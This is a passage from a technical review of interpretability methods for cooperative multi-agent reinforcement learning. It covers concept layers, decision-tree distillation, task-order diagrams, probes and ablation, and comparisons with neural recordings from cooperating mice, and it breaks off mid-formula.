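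Grupen considers this dependence on a single signal a sign of brittleness. It also makes the answer depend on which concepts are listed. If a cook usually faces the serving counter when it carries soup, either concept could signal the same stage of the work. Overwriting one concept at a time can also miss a signal, because an agent that can get the same information from two concepts may lose little when only one of them is wrong.

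The test for lazy agents overwrites an agent's concepts about itself. If the team's reward stays the same, the agent probably wasn't contributing. The reward fell sharply in a team with two productive cooks, slightly in a team where one cook did the work in a shared space, and not at all in a team where one cook never moved. Grupen interprets a smaller drop as a sign of a lazier agent. But a cook whose concepts have been overwritten can also get in its partner's way, which may explain part of the small drop in the shared space. Shapley values have the same problem.

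Grupen also applied the method to Clean Up, the social dilemma with apples and a polluted river. Overwriting concepts made the rewards of agents 1 and 2 fall together, which suggested that they were coordinating. Grupen then used a regression to find interventions with similar outcomes, and the strongest link was between agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of agent 4's orientation. Agent 4 was cleaning the river, and agent 1 was eating the apples that grew where agent 4 had been. Overwriting either concept caused agent 1 to collide with agent 2, so their rewards fell together even though they weren't coordinating. Grupen needed the replay to identify agent 1 as a free-rider, because the link shows only that the two interventions had similar results.

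Agents with the concept layer performed as well as ordinary ones in every environment tested when λ was 0.5 or below. They did worse when λ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more their reward fell to zero in almost every environment, because training focused on the concepts at the expense of the task.

### Coordination without watching

A team can also coordinate without its members monitoring one another. In the task with two crates, a pair of robots that always goes left coordinates perfectly. Overwriting robot A's concepts about robot B would not stop A from going left, so Grupen's test would classify the pair as independent.

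An experiment elsewhere in Grupen's dissertation shows that trained agents do learn such conventions. Three pursuers chased an evader, and each pursuer observed only its own position and the evader's. Each learned to approach from its own fixed angle, and together they could catch an evader that moved as fast as they did. Pursuers that ran straight at the evader began to fail at that speed. The fixed roles stopped working when the evader was faster than the pursuers, but pursuers that could see one another still caught it.

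A drop in reward after overwriting therefore shows that an agent was using information about its teammate as it acted. If the reward doesn't drop, the agents may be working independently or following a fixed convention. Pairing each agent with a partner from another training run could distinguish these cases. The left-going robot would fail with a partner that goes right, whereas a cook that works independently should lose little reward.

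### CMQ

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, moved the concept layer from the agents to the network that combines their values. Their method, CMQ, has 16 concepts, which it computes from the full state. Each concept k has a probability p_k of being active, and two ways of combining the agents' values, one for when it is active and one for when it is not:

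Q_k = p_k Q_k⁺ + (1 − p_k) Q_k⁻

Q_tot = Σ α_k Q_k + f(s)

The weights α_k come from attention, and f(s) depends only on the state. If Q_k⁺ is 8, Q_k⁻ is 2 and p_k is 0.1, the concept's value is 2.6. An expert who knows that the concept is active could set p_k to 1, which raises the value to 8.

But an expert would need to know what the concept means, and nobody has named any of the 16. Ge and colleagues call the concepts "supervised", yet the published training loss contains only the error in the team's value and no concept labels, so the concepts are learned and need not match any human idea of cooperation.

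CMQ also can't explain why a Stalker retreats. Its concepts are in the mixing network, which is needed only during training, so overwriting one would change the estimate of the team's value without changing any agent's action. Ge and colleagues describe such interventions but report no results.

They report that CMQ raised the average win rate by nearly 20 per cent over leading methods on very hard SMAC battles. Its results were nearly perfect in one of these battles, but it did not beat every rival in another. As evidence that the concepts are meaningful, they plot one randomly chosen concept over a single battle. One agent's contribution was high while it was under attack and strongly negative after it died. This pattern could reflect cooperation, but it could equally reflect the agent's health.

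### ELV

*Escaping Local Views*, published in September 2026, again has the agents themselves decide through concepts. Its method, ELV, compresses each agent's history into 16 slots, each a list of 16 numbers, and computes the agent's Q-values from the slots. Training uses no labels, but it requires the slots to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation and, when combined across the team, the full state.

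The researchers named the slots afterwards. They measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, then matched every part to a different slot. In the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, 11 slots received names such as "enemy 3" or "teammate 1". This matching gives every part of the observation its own slot even when several slots encode that part, so a slot's name is weak evidence of its meaning. The names also describe inputs, not forms of cooperation such as covering a retreat.

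| Method | What the concepts feed into | Who chose them | Who named them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zabounidis and colleagues | Each agent's action | Researchers | Researchers, before training |
| Grupen | Each agent's action | Researcher | Researcher, before training |
| CMQ | The team's estimated value | Learned | Nobody |
| ELV | Each agent's Q-values | Learned | Researchers, after training |

In one battle, the activity of the slot named "enemy 1" fell as that enemy moved away, rose when it came close and dropped sharply when it died, which supports the name.

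Each slot also has a switch, a number between 0 and 1 that blends an "absent" version of the slot with a "present" one. The researchers fixed one switch at a time and played ten battles per setting. The unmodified team won all ten of its battles.

| Slot's assigned name | Win rate, fixed at 0 | Win rate, fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
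| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The drops from 1.00 to 0.00 are too large to be chance, so some of these slots affect behaviour. The two teammate slots made a difference of only one or two battles. This is not enough to conclude, by Grupen's test, that the agents take little account of one another, because fixing the switch at 0 does not delete any information. ELV computes the "absent" version from the agent's history too. Information about teammates can also reach an agent through a shared summary of all the agents' concepts, which influences how much weight each agent gives to its own concepts.

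According to the published equations, the agents still need this shared summary after training, so they no longer act on their own observations alone. This makes the benchmark results harder to interpret. ELV won more than 90 per cent of the time in one very hard SMAC battle and did better than the other methods in all the SMACv2 battles. In a foraging task, its returns stayed about the same when the researchers reduced how far each agent could see, while another method's returns fell. *Escaping Local Views* credits the concepts for this, but agents that share information should cope better with a shorter sight range anyway. A fairer comparison would give the other method a shared summary as well.

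### Hidden information

Even when people supply both the concepts and the labels, a concept's value can encode information about something else. Suppose robot A estimates the probability that its partner is at the crate. When the partner is there, the estimate is 0.91 if the lamp is lit and 0.83 if it isn't. Both estimates count as "yes", so the concept is perfectly accurate, but the later layers can use the difference to detect whether the lamp is lit.

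Training may even encourage this. Lowering the estimate from 0.91 to 0.83 raises the log loss by about 0.09, or 0.009 after weighting by λ = 0.1. If knowing about the lamp reduces the reinforcement learning loss by more than that, training will favour the hidden signal.

Researchers call this concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal condition for one type:

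I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's estimate of it, Y is the correct output for the task, and I measures information as it did for QCoFr. Leakage occurs when the estimate contains more information about the correct output than the true concept does.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage in classifiers even when the named concepts were unrelated to the task. Training the concepts separately beforehand did not prevent it, nor did adding unnamed outputs or removing correlations between outputs. The soft model in the tag game uses the last two measures. Leakage is also easy to overlook because it does not directly affect performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out.

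However, it can also mean that correcting a real mistake makes the decision worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that a correction inserts only the intended information, which removes any extra information the later layers had learned to use.

Grupen tested for leakage in Clean Up by replacing all of the agents' estimates with the true values. The reward fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the concepts themselves. But the cooking teams were not tested this way, and their orientation concept is a separate number for each direction the teammate could face. Those numbers could also encode where the teammate is standing, which might explain why orientation alone seemed to matter. Supplying the true orientation, or rounding the estimate to a single direction, would help settle the question. If the team still cooked well,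 orientation as people understand it would be enough.

This test can't be used on CMQ or ELV, because a learned concept has no true value to substitute. Its meaning may also change between training runs. *Escaping Local Views* links concept 9 to a particular enemy "in this run", and nothing in training makes concept 9 mean the same thing in the next one. Researchers would have to name the concepts again for every trained team, then check the new names.

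Even with no leakage, a concept layer shows only the concept values an agent uses, not how it turns them into an action. In the crate example, one line of arithmetic turned the two distances into an action, but in Grupen's agents a two-layer neural network does this. A supervisor can read a cook's estimate that its teammate is beside the pot, but not what the cook would do if the teammate were one step further away.

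## Can a team's policy be rewritten as rules or explained in words?

A decision tree is a series of tests that each compare one observed quantity with a threshold, and every route through the tests ends in an action. A tree for robot A could have a single test that tells it to lift if robot B is within half a metre of the crate and to stay otherwise. A tree can also show what an agent would do if its teammate were one step further away. Good trees are hard to find directly, partly because the number of possible trees grows quickly with depth, as *SPOT* (2025) explains. Researchers therefore often train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it.

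### From a network to a tree

The simplest approach is to record the network as it plays and fit a tree to its actions. But a tree that makes one mistake may end up in a situation the network never got into, and the recordings contain no example of what to do there. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this by having the tree itself play during training. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

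1. The network, which acts as the teacher, plays several episodes. The algorithm records each situation and the teacher's action.
2. The algorithm draws a training sample from these records, favouring situations where a wrong action would cost the most.
3. It fits a tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays new episodes. For each situation the tree reaches, the algorithm looks up what the teacher would have done and adds this to the records.
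5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times, and the algorithm keeps the tree that scores best in test episodes.

The weight of a situation s in step 2 is the gap between the teacher's choice and the worst available action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of continuing from state s as the teacher would. If robot B is ready at the heavy crate, lifting is worth 10 to robot A and staying is worth 0, so the weight is 10. If robot A is still walking, and passing a table on the left is worth 8.1 while passing it on the right is worth 8.0, the weight is 0.1. The first situation is 100 times as likely to enter the sample, so a small tree uses its few tests on situations where the choice of action makes a large difference.

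Bastani and colleagues report that VIPER's trees were about ten times smaller than those of an earlier method without weights. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size did about equally well in the original Atari version of Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

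### Two trees and a light crate

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams in two ways. The simpler method, IVIPER, fits one agent's tree at a time while its teammates keep their networks. The second, MAVIPER, fits the trees together.

Suppose the crate is light enough for one robot to lift, the team still earns 10, and both networks have learned to lift. The methods give this situation very different weights. (HYDRAVIPER is a later method.)

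| Method | Robot B's action in the calculation | Weight for robot A |
|---|---|---|
| IVIPER | Lifts, as its network would | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| MAVIPER | Average over lifting and staying | ½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 5 |
| HYDRAVIPER | Worst combination of both robots' actions | 10 − 0 = 10 |

IVIPER gives this situation a weight of 0 for both robots, so it appears in neither training sample. Each tree still does well when its partner is a network, because the network lifts the crate. But when the two trees are paired, the crate stays on the ground if neither happens to lift.

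MAVIPER also grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before it adds a test to one tree, it predicts what the other trees will do once they are finished, and drops examples in which too few of them would act correctly. This helps when the trees are too small to learn everything. Suppose two robots must lift each crate together, tall and flat crates need different grips, and each robot's tree is too small to learn both grips. If the trees were fitted separately, robot A's might learn the grip for tall crates and robot B's the grip for flat ones, so the robots would never lift anything together. If each tree trains only on crates that the other robot can handle, both can learn the same grip, and the robots can lift one type of crate.

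Milani and colleagues tested the methods in physical deception, a game in which two defenders must cover two targets. An adversary tries to reach the real target but doesn't know which one it is. Both IVIPER defenders' trees relied mostly on the position of the real target, whereas the MAVIPER defenders most commonly concentrated on a different target each. Against a range of opponents, the MAVIPER defenders succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the IVIPER defenders.

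### HYDRAVIPER

MAVIPER is slow because it repeatedly predicts what unfinished trees will do. HYDRAVIPER, from *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025), coordinates the agents through the training sample instead. It averages the teammates' Q-values and weights each situation by how much the team would lose from its worst joint action, then trains a separate tree for each agent on the same sample. It also saves time by discarding situations where the joint action hardly matters and by giving more test episodes to the most promising sets of trees.

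Chen and colleagues used four simulated tasks: physical deception, a navigation game in which three agents cover three targets without colliding, traffic light control at three junctions in Cologne, and the same at seven junctions in Ingolstadt. No tree was more than four tests deep. The times below include fitting the trees but not training the networks.

| Task and measure | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
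|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 (41 min) | 144.4 (353 min) | 144.5 (3 min) |
| Physical deception, reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 (34 min) | 7.74 (196 min) | 7.72 (20 min) |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 (564 min) | 25.9 (625 min) | 16.7 (228 min) |
| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 (1,265 min) | 24.3 (978 min) | 19.8 (188 min) |

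HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER in the two games with a fraction of the computing time and had the shortest queues in both cities. When Chen and colleagues replaced HYDRAVIPER's team weights with IVIPER's individual ones, results got worse in navigation and, by a smaller margin, in Cologne, which supports the reasoning about the light crate. The case for MAVIPER's own way of coordinating is weaker, because MAVIPER did worse than IVIPER on the traffic tasks and its lead in physical deception was within the noise this time.

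In navigation, which most clearly requires agents to keep track of one another, every set of trees did worse than the networks. Trees with only two or three levels did even worse, because a good policy must account for the other agents and the targets.

Trees fitted only to recordings of the networks' own play did badly in Ingolstadt, where they produced queues of 169.4, according to the appendix of *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*. Those trees also lacked weighting, so comparing them with the improved trees doesn't show how much each change helped.

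Chen and colleagues print the tree for one Ingolstadt junction. Its first test is how many vehicles are waiting to turn left from a side street. If there are few, the next tests mostly concern traffic on the main road, and if there are many, they concern turning traffic from the side street. A traffic engineer could follow this easily. But every test is about a queue for some turning movement, and none uses the state of another junction's lights. The seven trees may coordinate through their combined thresholds, which can't be seen in any single tree. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the trees help people understand the policies, and say that this would take user studies.

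### Replacing a network or explaining it

Saulières uses "surrogate model" to mean a readable substitute that helps people understand an opaque policy. Milani and colleagues instead intended their trees to control the agents, so they compared the trees' scores with the networks' scores rather than how similarly the two behaved.

If the tree replaces the network, the tree itself chooses the actions, so faithfulness is guaranteed and we only need to know whether it acts well. If the network stays in control, the tree has to choose the same actions as the network to explain it, and a high score doesn't show that it does. In Ingolstadt, queues were 14 per cent shorter under HYDRAVIPER's trees than under the networks, so the trees must have acted differently at least some of the time. They are therefore worse explanations of the networks, even though they are better controllers.

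Even perfect agreement with an agent's recorded actions may cover very little of its possible behavior. *ReShap* (2026) includes a tree distilled from an agent playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree has no tests and always chooses action 8, because the agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded steps. The tree describes the recordings accurately and usefully exposes a strange policy, but it doesn't show what the network would do in a situation it didn't encounter.

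A replacement tree can also fail outside the situations it was tested in. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a toy version of Pong that achieved a perfect score. A verification program then checked the tree against the rules of the game and found a case in which it would miss the ball. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the game and not the tree. Still, it would have been much harder to find the error in a neural network. (Their trees had up to 1,000 nodes, which a program can check but a person can't take in.)

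Readable rules are also easier to repair. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into rules for Overcooked, with one tree that predicts the teammate's next move and another that chooses the agent's own. In one kitchen, an automatic review found a branch that made the agent pick up a dish too early, while the pot still needed attention. After this and other repairs, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7, though this is a single example. Unlike the traffic tree, this policy also makes the cooperation visible, because one of its trees predicts the teammate.

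### Who did what, and in what order

Researchers can also summarise a team's behaviour without rewriting its policies. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise which tasks agents completed, who worked together and which task came first. Their agents have no central controller or common clock, so each agent's record gives only the order of its own tasks.

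Suppose three rescue robots leave these records:

| Robot | Tasks, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Remove obstacle, rescue victim |
| 2 | Check stairs, rescue victim |
| 3 | Fight fire |

The method draws one node for each task and labels it with the robots that did it. It then draws an arrow from each task to the next one by the same robot, and removes any arrow between two tasks that a longer path already connects. The result is a Hasse diagram, a standard way of drawing a partial order. Here, arrows lead from the obstacle and the stairs to the victim. Robots 1 and 2 share the victim node, which shows that they cooperated and links their two records. No arrow connects the fire to another task, because the records don't show whether robot 3 fought it before or after the rescue.

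Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct, meaning that every route through it respects the order of each agent's tasks, and complete, meaning that each agent's full sequence appears on some route. But the diagram shows only completed tasks. If robot 3 had waited at a doorway to let robot 1 pass, that cooperation would not appear.

With nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams averaged 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a set of single-agent graphs placed side by side. This comparison favors the diagrams, because each covers one episode while the graphs cover 100. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so showing them all would take about 800 nodes. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing users the most frequent diagrams, but here each occurred only once. They point out that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows, though plans with the same number of arrows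 can still be quite different.

### "When", "Why not" and "What"

The same diagrams can answer questions. For a "When" question, the method compares the points where the agents complete the task with the points where they don't, and looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates them. A fixed template turns these into a sentence, with "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for tasks that could have come before or after. A "Why not" question compares the user's situation with successful cases and reports what is missing. A "What" question lists the tasks that come next. For the three robots, the answers would be roughly:

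| Question | Certain | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim? | After the obstacle and the stairs | After the fire |
| Why don't they, if only the stairs are left to check? | The stairs | – |
| What happens after robot 2 checks the stairs? | The rescue | The obstacle, the fire |

The diagrams don't provide enough evidence for the word "must." If robot 2 always checks the stairs on its way to the victim, the answer will be that it must check them, even if the robots could carry out the rescue without that check. To find out whether the check is necessary, someone would have to block the stairs and see whether the rescue still happens.

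"Certain" is also misleading in answers to "What" questions. The published procedure collects every task that directly followed the one in question in any episode, so a task that followed once counts the same as one that always followed. The longer version of *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports an answer from a foraging game with nine tasks that listed all eight other tasks as certain and none as uncertain. Such an answer tells a user little about what comes next.

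An answer can also be too uncertain to use. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the "When" answer listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, which accurately reflected how little the records showed about order.

### Two user studies

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people and the answers on 21 others, recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant answered six questions using the new method and six using a comparison method adapted from single-agent research.

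People answered an average of 4.25 questions correctly with the new summaries, which consisted of a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, and 3.1 with the side-by-side graphs. As with the reward bars, they didn't feel much better informed. They rated the new summaries slightly higher for completeness, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on the other six scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust.

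The second study used search-and-rescue scenarios with four agents and four tasks. People answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three question types. The average improvement was 2.2 to 3.0 times the standard deviation of the improvement across participants, which is a very large effect. Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales and took no longer to answer.

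The questions probably explain part of the size of the effect. In one example, the explanation lists two tasks that will follow and one, fighting a fire, that may follow. Participants then had to select, "based on the explanation", every task that could come next. The comparison method doesn't list uncertain tasks, so participants who used it couldn't have known about the fire. The study shows that people can read the new explanations and draw the intended conclusions. It doesn't test whether those conclusions are true of the robots. If an explanation wrongly said that a task must happen, participants who believed it would still have been marked correct.

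## What can be learned from a trained network without redesigning it?

Task diagrams and decision trees describe what agents do without examining the inside of the original network. Researchers can also study the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an observation. They may ask whether the activations contain certain information, such as a partner's position, or whether that information affects what the agent does. These questions need separate tests because a network can carry information that it never uses.

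### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear:

prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and researchers fit w and b to recorded examples without changing the network. If the probe predicts the partner's position accurately in new situations, the activations contain that information.

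Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting activations to zero, and measures how the agent's behaviour changes. Activation patching runs the network in two situations and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the agent then acts as it did in the first run, that activation matters to the decision.

Suppose robot A is at the crate and its network has three units. Unit 1 is 1 when the partner is ready and 0 otherwise, unit 2 is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise, and unit 3 is always 1. "Stay" scores 0, and the score for "lift" is

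score(lift) = 4h₁ + 0h₂ + 3h₃ − 5

The robot lifts when the partner is ready and the lamp is lit (a score of 2), and stays when the partner is away and the lamp is off (a score of −2).

| | Unit 1 (partner) | Unit 2 (lamp) | Unit 3 (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner ready, lamp lit: score after setting the unit to 0 | −2, stays | 2, lifts | −1, stays |
| Partner away, lamp off: score after copying in the unit's value from the other situation | 2, lifts | −2, stays | −2, stays |

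A probe could predict the partner's presence from unit 1 and the lamp from unit 2 equally well, but the robot's choice doesn't depend on unit 2. Ablating unit 3 also stops the robot from lifting, although unit 3 contains no information about the partner. The robot stops because the rest of the network relies on a value that unit 3 normally always supplies. Patching avoids this mistake by using only values that the network itself produces, though it can still combine them in ways that never occur naturally.

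Ablating one unit at a time can miss information that another unit also carries, just as overwriting one concept at a time can. Even a clear effect doesn't establish what a unit represents. Unit 1, for example, might respond to any large object beside the crate. Testing this would require putting a large box there and seeing whether the robot lifts.

### The case for post hoc methods

Poupart and colleagues argue for post hoc methods partly because researchers can apply them to existing networks, at any stage of training, without the computation needed to fit a substitute such as a decision tree. They suggest using probes to track which concepts each agent learns during training, as other researchers did with the chess program AlphaZero. They also suggest making the members of a swarm more cooperative through steering, which changes an agent's activations to favour certain behaviour. Finally,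 they propose identifying teams within a large group by looking for clusters in the weights of a mixing network such as QMIX's.

Poupart and colleagues call these research directions speculative and warn that post hoc methods often yield measures with limited predictive power. The methods come mainly from image recognition and language processing, and most of the examples in reinforcement learning involve single agents. Each use needs its own test, as the proposal for mixing networks shows. QMIX's mixing network can cancel out a change in the scale of an agent's values, so clusters based on the size of its weights may not correspond to teams.

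### Mice that wait for each other

Two studies from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have since applied such methods to interacting agents and compared the results with recordings from mice. The one that deals directly with cooperation is *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, a transparent divider with holes in it separated two thirsty mice. Each mouse had one port to poke with its nose and another that dispensed water. Both received water only if they poked within a set time of each other, which shrank from 3 seconds to 1.5 and finally to 0.75 over 30 daily sessions.

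After training, 76 per cent of the pairs coordinated better than chance, as estimated by shuffling the timing of one mouse's pokes. Successful mice approached the divider, waited near the port for their partner and touched noses through the holes before poking. An opaque divider reduced coordination and almost eliminated the waiting. Mice also coordinated no better than chance when each could earn water alone, or when only one of the two needed the other. These controls make it unlikely that the mice had simply learned a rhythm or copied each other.

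The researchers recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a brain region involved in social decisions. Some neurons followed the mouse's own position and others followed its partner's. With the opaque divider, the share of neurons that followed the partner's position fell by 76 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for those that followed the mouse's own. Mice with a larger share of partner neurons cooperated better, but this explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in performance. The share of neurons that followed the mouse's own position did not predict performance.

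All this shows that information about the partner was present. To test whether the ACC mattered, Jiang and colleagues used a drug to suppress its activity. The mice then had fewer successful trials and spent less time approaching, waiting and touching noses, although they poked about as often as before and were no less sociable in a separate test. In another experiment, the researchers silenced the ACC with light for one second. Doing this just before the mice poked lowered the success rate, but doing it afterwards had no effect on later trials.

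### Hold and proceed units

The artificial agents learned a similar task on an 8 by 8 grid with a barrier down the middle. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units and received the coordinates of both agents, both poke ports and its own water port. The ports moved after every successful trial, so the agents couldn't succeed by repeating a fixed route. They had to poke within two time steps of each other, and the reward was

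reward = 4 × successful trials − 0.5 × failed pokes − 0.1 × other steps

Waiting three steps for a partner therefore costs 0.3, less than a single failed poke.

The agents learned to pause or step back when their partner was further from its port. Removing the partner's coordinates from their input greatly reduced their success, but made no difference to agents at an earlier stage of training, when each earned rewards alone.

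Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly the networks represented the partner. They calculated how much of the variation in a network's activity both agents' positions could explain, then how much of that explanatory power was lost when they shuffled the partner's positions in time. The loss was larger for cooperative agents than for agents from the earlier stage, although both had received the partner's coordinates. Training to cooperate seems to have made the network represent the partner more strongly. But the cooperative networks were the earlier networks after another 4,000 rounds of training, so part of the change could be due to longer training.

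The ablation results are more informative. The researchers identified "hold" units, which were most active when the agent was near its port and its partner was far away, and "proceed" units, which were most active when both were near. They then zeroed as many as 40 units of one type. Removing random units had little effect, whether the researchers matched the number of units or the amount of variation in activity. The table compares the results with the effect of the drug in mice.

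| Intervention | Successful trials | Failed trials | Total pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without hold units | Fewer | More | Little change |
| Agents without proceed units | Fewer | No increase | 73 per cent fewer |
| Mice with ACC activity suppressed | Fewer | No significant change | No significant change |

Agents without hold units poked too early, and agents without proceed units mostly stopped poking. These failures match the units' names, whereas general damage to the network should have produced similar failures in both cases. The names may still overstate what the units do, because the researchers selected them by how they responded to distances. A hold unit might only signal that the partner is further away, and other units might turn that signal into a decision to wait. Patching could test how specific the units are. If researchers copied the hold units' activity from a trial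 with a distant partner into one with a partner at its port, the agent should wait even though its partner is already in position.

Jiang and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, then had agents practise with many different partners until they could cooperate with agents they had never met. Their results are therefore less likely than those of most studies so far to reflect a convention that only one pair shares.

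### Shared activity without a shared goal

The other UCLA study looked for activity that two brains have in common. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, recorded pairs of mice that were free to sniff, chase or fight each other. At each moment t, the recordings give one list of activity levels for each mouse, x(t) and y(t). The method finds weights u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

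covariance of u · x(t) and v · y(t)

It then finds further pairs of weights at right angles to the earlier ones. Pairs whose activity correlates more than expected by chance form the shared subspace, and the remaining activity forms each mouse's unique subspace.

The neurons came from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, another region involved in social behaviour. About 30 per cent of the variation in activity was shared between the mice among neurons that mainly inhibit others, compared with about 5 per cent among neurons that mainly excite others. When a barrier separated the mice, neither type had a significant shared subspace. The unique subspace mostly reflected a mouse's own behaviour, whereas the shared one also reflected what the partner was doing, even when their movements were unrelated.

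Zhang and colleagues then trained two agents with opposing aims. An explorer earned rewards for visiting new squares, and a chaser earned them for bumping into the explorer. Their networks also developed a shared subspace. Agents that earned nothing for interacting had almost no shared subspace, even when they could see each other, so seeing the same surroundings was not enough to produce one.

To test whether the shared activity mattered, the researchers removed the chaser's ten strongest shared dimensions before the network chose each action. This is ablation applied to a combination of units. For a dimension with weights w of length 1, the new activity is

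h′ = h − (w · h) w

If w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), then w · h is 3 and the new activity is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along w. The altered chaser bumped into the explorer less often, kept it in view for less time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of random variation caused no significant decline.

The chaser needed something in the shared subspace, but this doesn't show that its activity needed to be synchronized with the explorer's. If both networks track the gap between the two agents, their activity will be correlated. Removing that activity from the chaser also removes its information about where the explorer is, which would be enough to disrupt the chase.

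The shared subspace also does not show whether agents are cooperating, because shared activity seems to accompany many kinds of interaction. The chaser and explorer had a shared subspace although they were opponents, and in mice the subspace was larger in pairs that fought more. Shared dimensions also appeared in three other simulated environments, some with collaborative goals.

### Comparing a mouse with a network

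Some similarity between the mice and the agents was likely from the start. If a reward depends on two individuals acting at nearly the same moment, and neither can rely on a fixed rhythm, each needs information about the other. Any brain or network that solves the task will probably represent the partner. Finding such signals in both supports the idea that the task requires them, but mice and agents could still make the decision in quite different ways. The agents also received exact coordinates, while the mice had to watch their partners. The mice touched noses too, which the agents had no need to do.

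The interventions in mice and agents don't match closely enough to settle this. Suppressing the ACC in mice reduced successful trials without significantly changing failures or total pokes, and neither ablation in the agents produced this pattern. The two results can still be consistent, because the drug affected many kinds of ACC neurons. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the causal role of specific representations in mice remains untested. The agents do suggest that if hold neurons in mice work like hold units in the network, silencing only those neurons should make mice poke too early.

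*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that covers the same nose-poke task, instead uses the mouse findings to design agents. It describes a network with two attention heads that processes the scene from the agent's viewpoint. Without instruction, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with one head or an ordinary image-processing network. This is evidence that separating the two kinds of information is useful, whether or not a mouse's brain separates them the same way.

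### Training a representation of the partner

In the UCLA studies, agents developed a representation of their partner because it helped them earn rewards. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to form such a representation, then tested what the representation contained. The method is named after theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or intends.

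During training, the partner is a copy of the same model and writes out its reasoning before it acts. The method selects ten of the partner's internal activation vectors, spread from the beginning to the end of that reasoning. The main agent must predict these vectors from its own information alone:

loss = 1 − average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The training gives no reward for doing well at the task, so it is not reinforcement learning. During a game, the agent first produces its ten predicted vectors, which become part of the input for its reasoning and action.

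In Overcooked, the vectors raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words scored 97.6. An agent told its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so the vectors provided about half the improvement that came from knowing the partner's plan. The method also helped when the partner was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model not used in training.

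The vectors might raise the score by giving general hints about how to play rather than by describing the partner. To test this, Sivakumaran and colleagues also derived vectors from corrupted contexts, in which they had changed the kitchen layout or given the partner a hostile intention. They measured how well each set of vectors predicted the partner's true reasoning, using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. Vectors from the true context gave lower perplexity than vectors from either corrupted one. The vectors also helped the agent answer direct questions about its partner's beliefs, desires and next actions.

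The hostile intention is the more convincing of the two corruptions, because it concerns the partner itself. Vectors from the wrong kitchen could predict the partner's reasoning badly just because they describe the wrong kitchen. But perplexity, like a probe, measures what information the vectors contain, not whether the agent uses it. A direct test of use would be to give the agent vectors from the wrong context in the middle of a game. If the agent relies on them, it should prepare for a partner with different plans, for example by leaving a dish for a partner who doesn't intend to fetch it.

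### When teammates expect different returns

Researchers can sometimes learn about a network from its outputs without examining its hidden units. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) starts from the fact that teammates with a common reward should expect roughly the same return. If one agent's best action has a Q-value of 100 and its teammate's has a Q-value of 20, at least one agent's prediction of what will happen next is probably wrong.

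They add up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|

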